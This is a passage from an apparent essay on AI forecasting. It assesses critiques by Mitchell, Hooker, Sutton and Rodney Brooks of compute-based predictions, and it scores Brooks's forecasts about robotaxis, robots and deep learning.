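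In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. One is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer needs only the brain's computing power and the right software. She gives Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s as an example, and argues that human thinking depends on having a body. Language models now write and program well without a body, which counts against a strong version of her view. Her point is more convincing for robots, where it resembles Brooks's argument about touch. Another fallacy she describes is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. A smooth benchmark curve can't show whether such success is a first step, because the benchmark may leave out what is hard.

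### Hooker and the limits of scaling

Recent critics focus on premise 2, that a method stops rewarding extra compute. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist formerly at the AI company Cohere, asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger is always better. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that it is not, and that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), her examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. She also found a similar trend in two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

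These comparisons weaken forecasts from compute less than they seem to, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama model and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. The Llama model therefore had about 1/22 of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction between models released seven months apart is still impressive, and it shows that compute alone is a poor way to compare models from different developers. It doesn't show that the same developer would gain nothing from a larger run with the newer methods.

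Fortune (2026) reports that Hooker now runs Adaption Labs, a start-up studying how models can learn without the usual training method, so she has a commercial interest in the end of scaling. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and has also founded an AI company, gives a similar history. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow. If he is right, a forecast fitted to the years of scaling would be based on an unusual period.

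Sutton does not treat his essay as a forecast that today's methods will succeed. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models exploit massive computation but also depend on human knowledge, in the form of text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Sutton and enthusiasts for scaling can therefore agree that computing power drove past progress and still disagree about which methods should get more of it.

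The Transformer's advantage grows in larger training runs, which suggests that ideas and computing power also depend on each other. The objection therefore succeeds against forecasts that use hardware alone to predict when human-level AI will arrive. It is much weaker against short-term forecasts, because developers can keep scaling up an existing method while they look for the next one.

### Four time scales

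Even if a hardware curve showed when a laboratory would first build a capable robot, Brooks would object to using that date to predict when such robots will be common. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people make wildly wrong predictions when they see fast progress in one and expect it in another.

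| Time scale | Brooks's estimate | His example | What more computing power could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research ideas | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Artificial neurons in 1943, success at labelling images in 2012 | Speed up experiments and make costly methods practical |
| Hype | Months | Bus advertisements for AI agents in San Francisco, none in mid-2025 and almost everywhere a year later | Little, except by producing impressive demonstrations |
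| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | A self-driving car near Munich in 1987, a still small robotaxi fleet in 2026 | Make each copy cheaper to run |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of deployment | Electricity in homes, container shipping | Help only indirectly, through deployment |

Computing power affects progress in the laboratory more than deployment. Brooks says that once an idea works in the laboratory, major improvements can arrive every six months or so, and people are most tempted to extrapolate during those years. Deployment depends more on factories, permits, repairs and customers' habits. In his 2017 essay, he noted that many cars bought that year would still be on the road in 2040. Factories still used a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one major manufacturer of it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

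This objection hardly affects Moravec's claim that AI improves with hardware, because that claim was about what programs can do. It is more serious for Cotra's forecast. She defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, but her model calculates when somebody can afford to train it. If Brooks is right, the effect on growth could come decades after the training becomes affordable.

Brooks's estimates of how long technologies take to be adopted are much less precise than they look, because they depend on the starting date he chooses. Linux took 21 years from its creation in 1991 to its adoption by Microsoft, but 43 years from the start of Unix, on which it was based. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology he listed, but he gave no measurements to show that the speed of adoption had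 stayed constant.

His rule for robots, as Wladawsky-Berger reports it, is that a robot needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each additional nine of reliability. At the average rate Sartor and Thompson found for tasks a robot has seen in training, cutting failures tenfold takes about 370 times as much data. If robot data grew by about 80% a year, this would take ten years, which matches the rule. If it grew tenfold a year, it would take two and a half. The rule may describe the past well, but the wait depends on how fast data grows, and computing power could shorten it if simulation ever produces useful data for manipulation.

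Brooks's own figures also include hardware that spread fast. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. Brooks admits that this growth of 38% a year surprised him, and calls it very high for any complex technology. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. A fleet of that size would reach 1% of American cars in about 20 years if it grew by 38% a year, or in nine years if it doubled every year. Even fast growth for a physical product is slower than the growth of training compute, which increases fivefold each year.

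This objection could fail if AI systems took over much of the engineering, planning and customer support that deployment requires, because they could then speed up the later stages as well. Davidson's model includes a similar feedback loop for research. Such a speedup in deployment is possible, but somebody must still build the robots, and owners may not replace machines that still work.

### Brooks's forecasting record

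On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave most forecasts a date before which the event would not happen, and a few a date by which it would. In January 2026 he concluded that the forecasts had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

He then settled seven more predictions early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He made this prediction easier to disprove by counting services like Waymo's, in which people help the cars remotely. Brooks is very likely right. Even if Waymo reaches ten cities in 2026, as planned, it would have to expand fivefold in 2027, and it stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

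He also declared correct his predictions that, before 2028, no robot in use would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks and none would carry packages from a van through a front door. He thinks both kinds of robot are much further away.

A "not before" forecast is a weak test of accuracy. "Not before 2028" comes true whether the event happens in 2029 or never, and "not before 2060" would have scored just as well so far. These successes show that Brooks was not too pessimistic, as people said he was in 2018, but they don't show that his dates were accurate. He was too pessimistic about San Francisco's robotaxis, which came close to a service he had not expected before 2032.

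Brooks's record on AI software is worse. He predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of papers already published. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced the Transformer had appeared in June 2017. But Brooks concedes that he had "no idea it would be LLMs" and that he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023 he still thought the next big thing might combine neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

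In 2017 Brooks called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" and denied that AI would keep improving by regular steps. Larger deep learning training runs then brought fairly regular gains for years. His essay also described a program that could label a photograph of people playing Frisbee but had no chance of answering what shape a Frisbee is. That was true of programs at the time, but current models that handle both images and text answer such questions easily. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) quoted his warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Two years later he described massive investment and the craziest hype he had seen in fifty years.

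He has judged progress in robotics more accurately than progress in language models, while forecasters who relied on computing power have tended to do the reverse. This fits his career of building machines and selling them to customers. It is also a reason to give his doubts about household robots more weight than his doubts about software.

His next forecast about robots will be harder to score. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he allows that it may improve markedly in the meantime and names no task that would prove him wrong.
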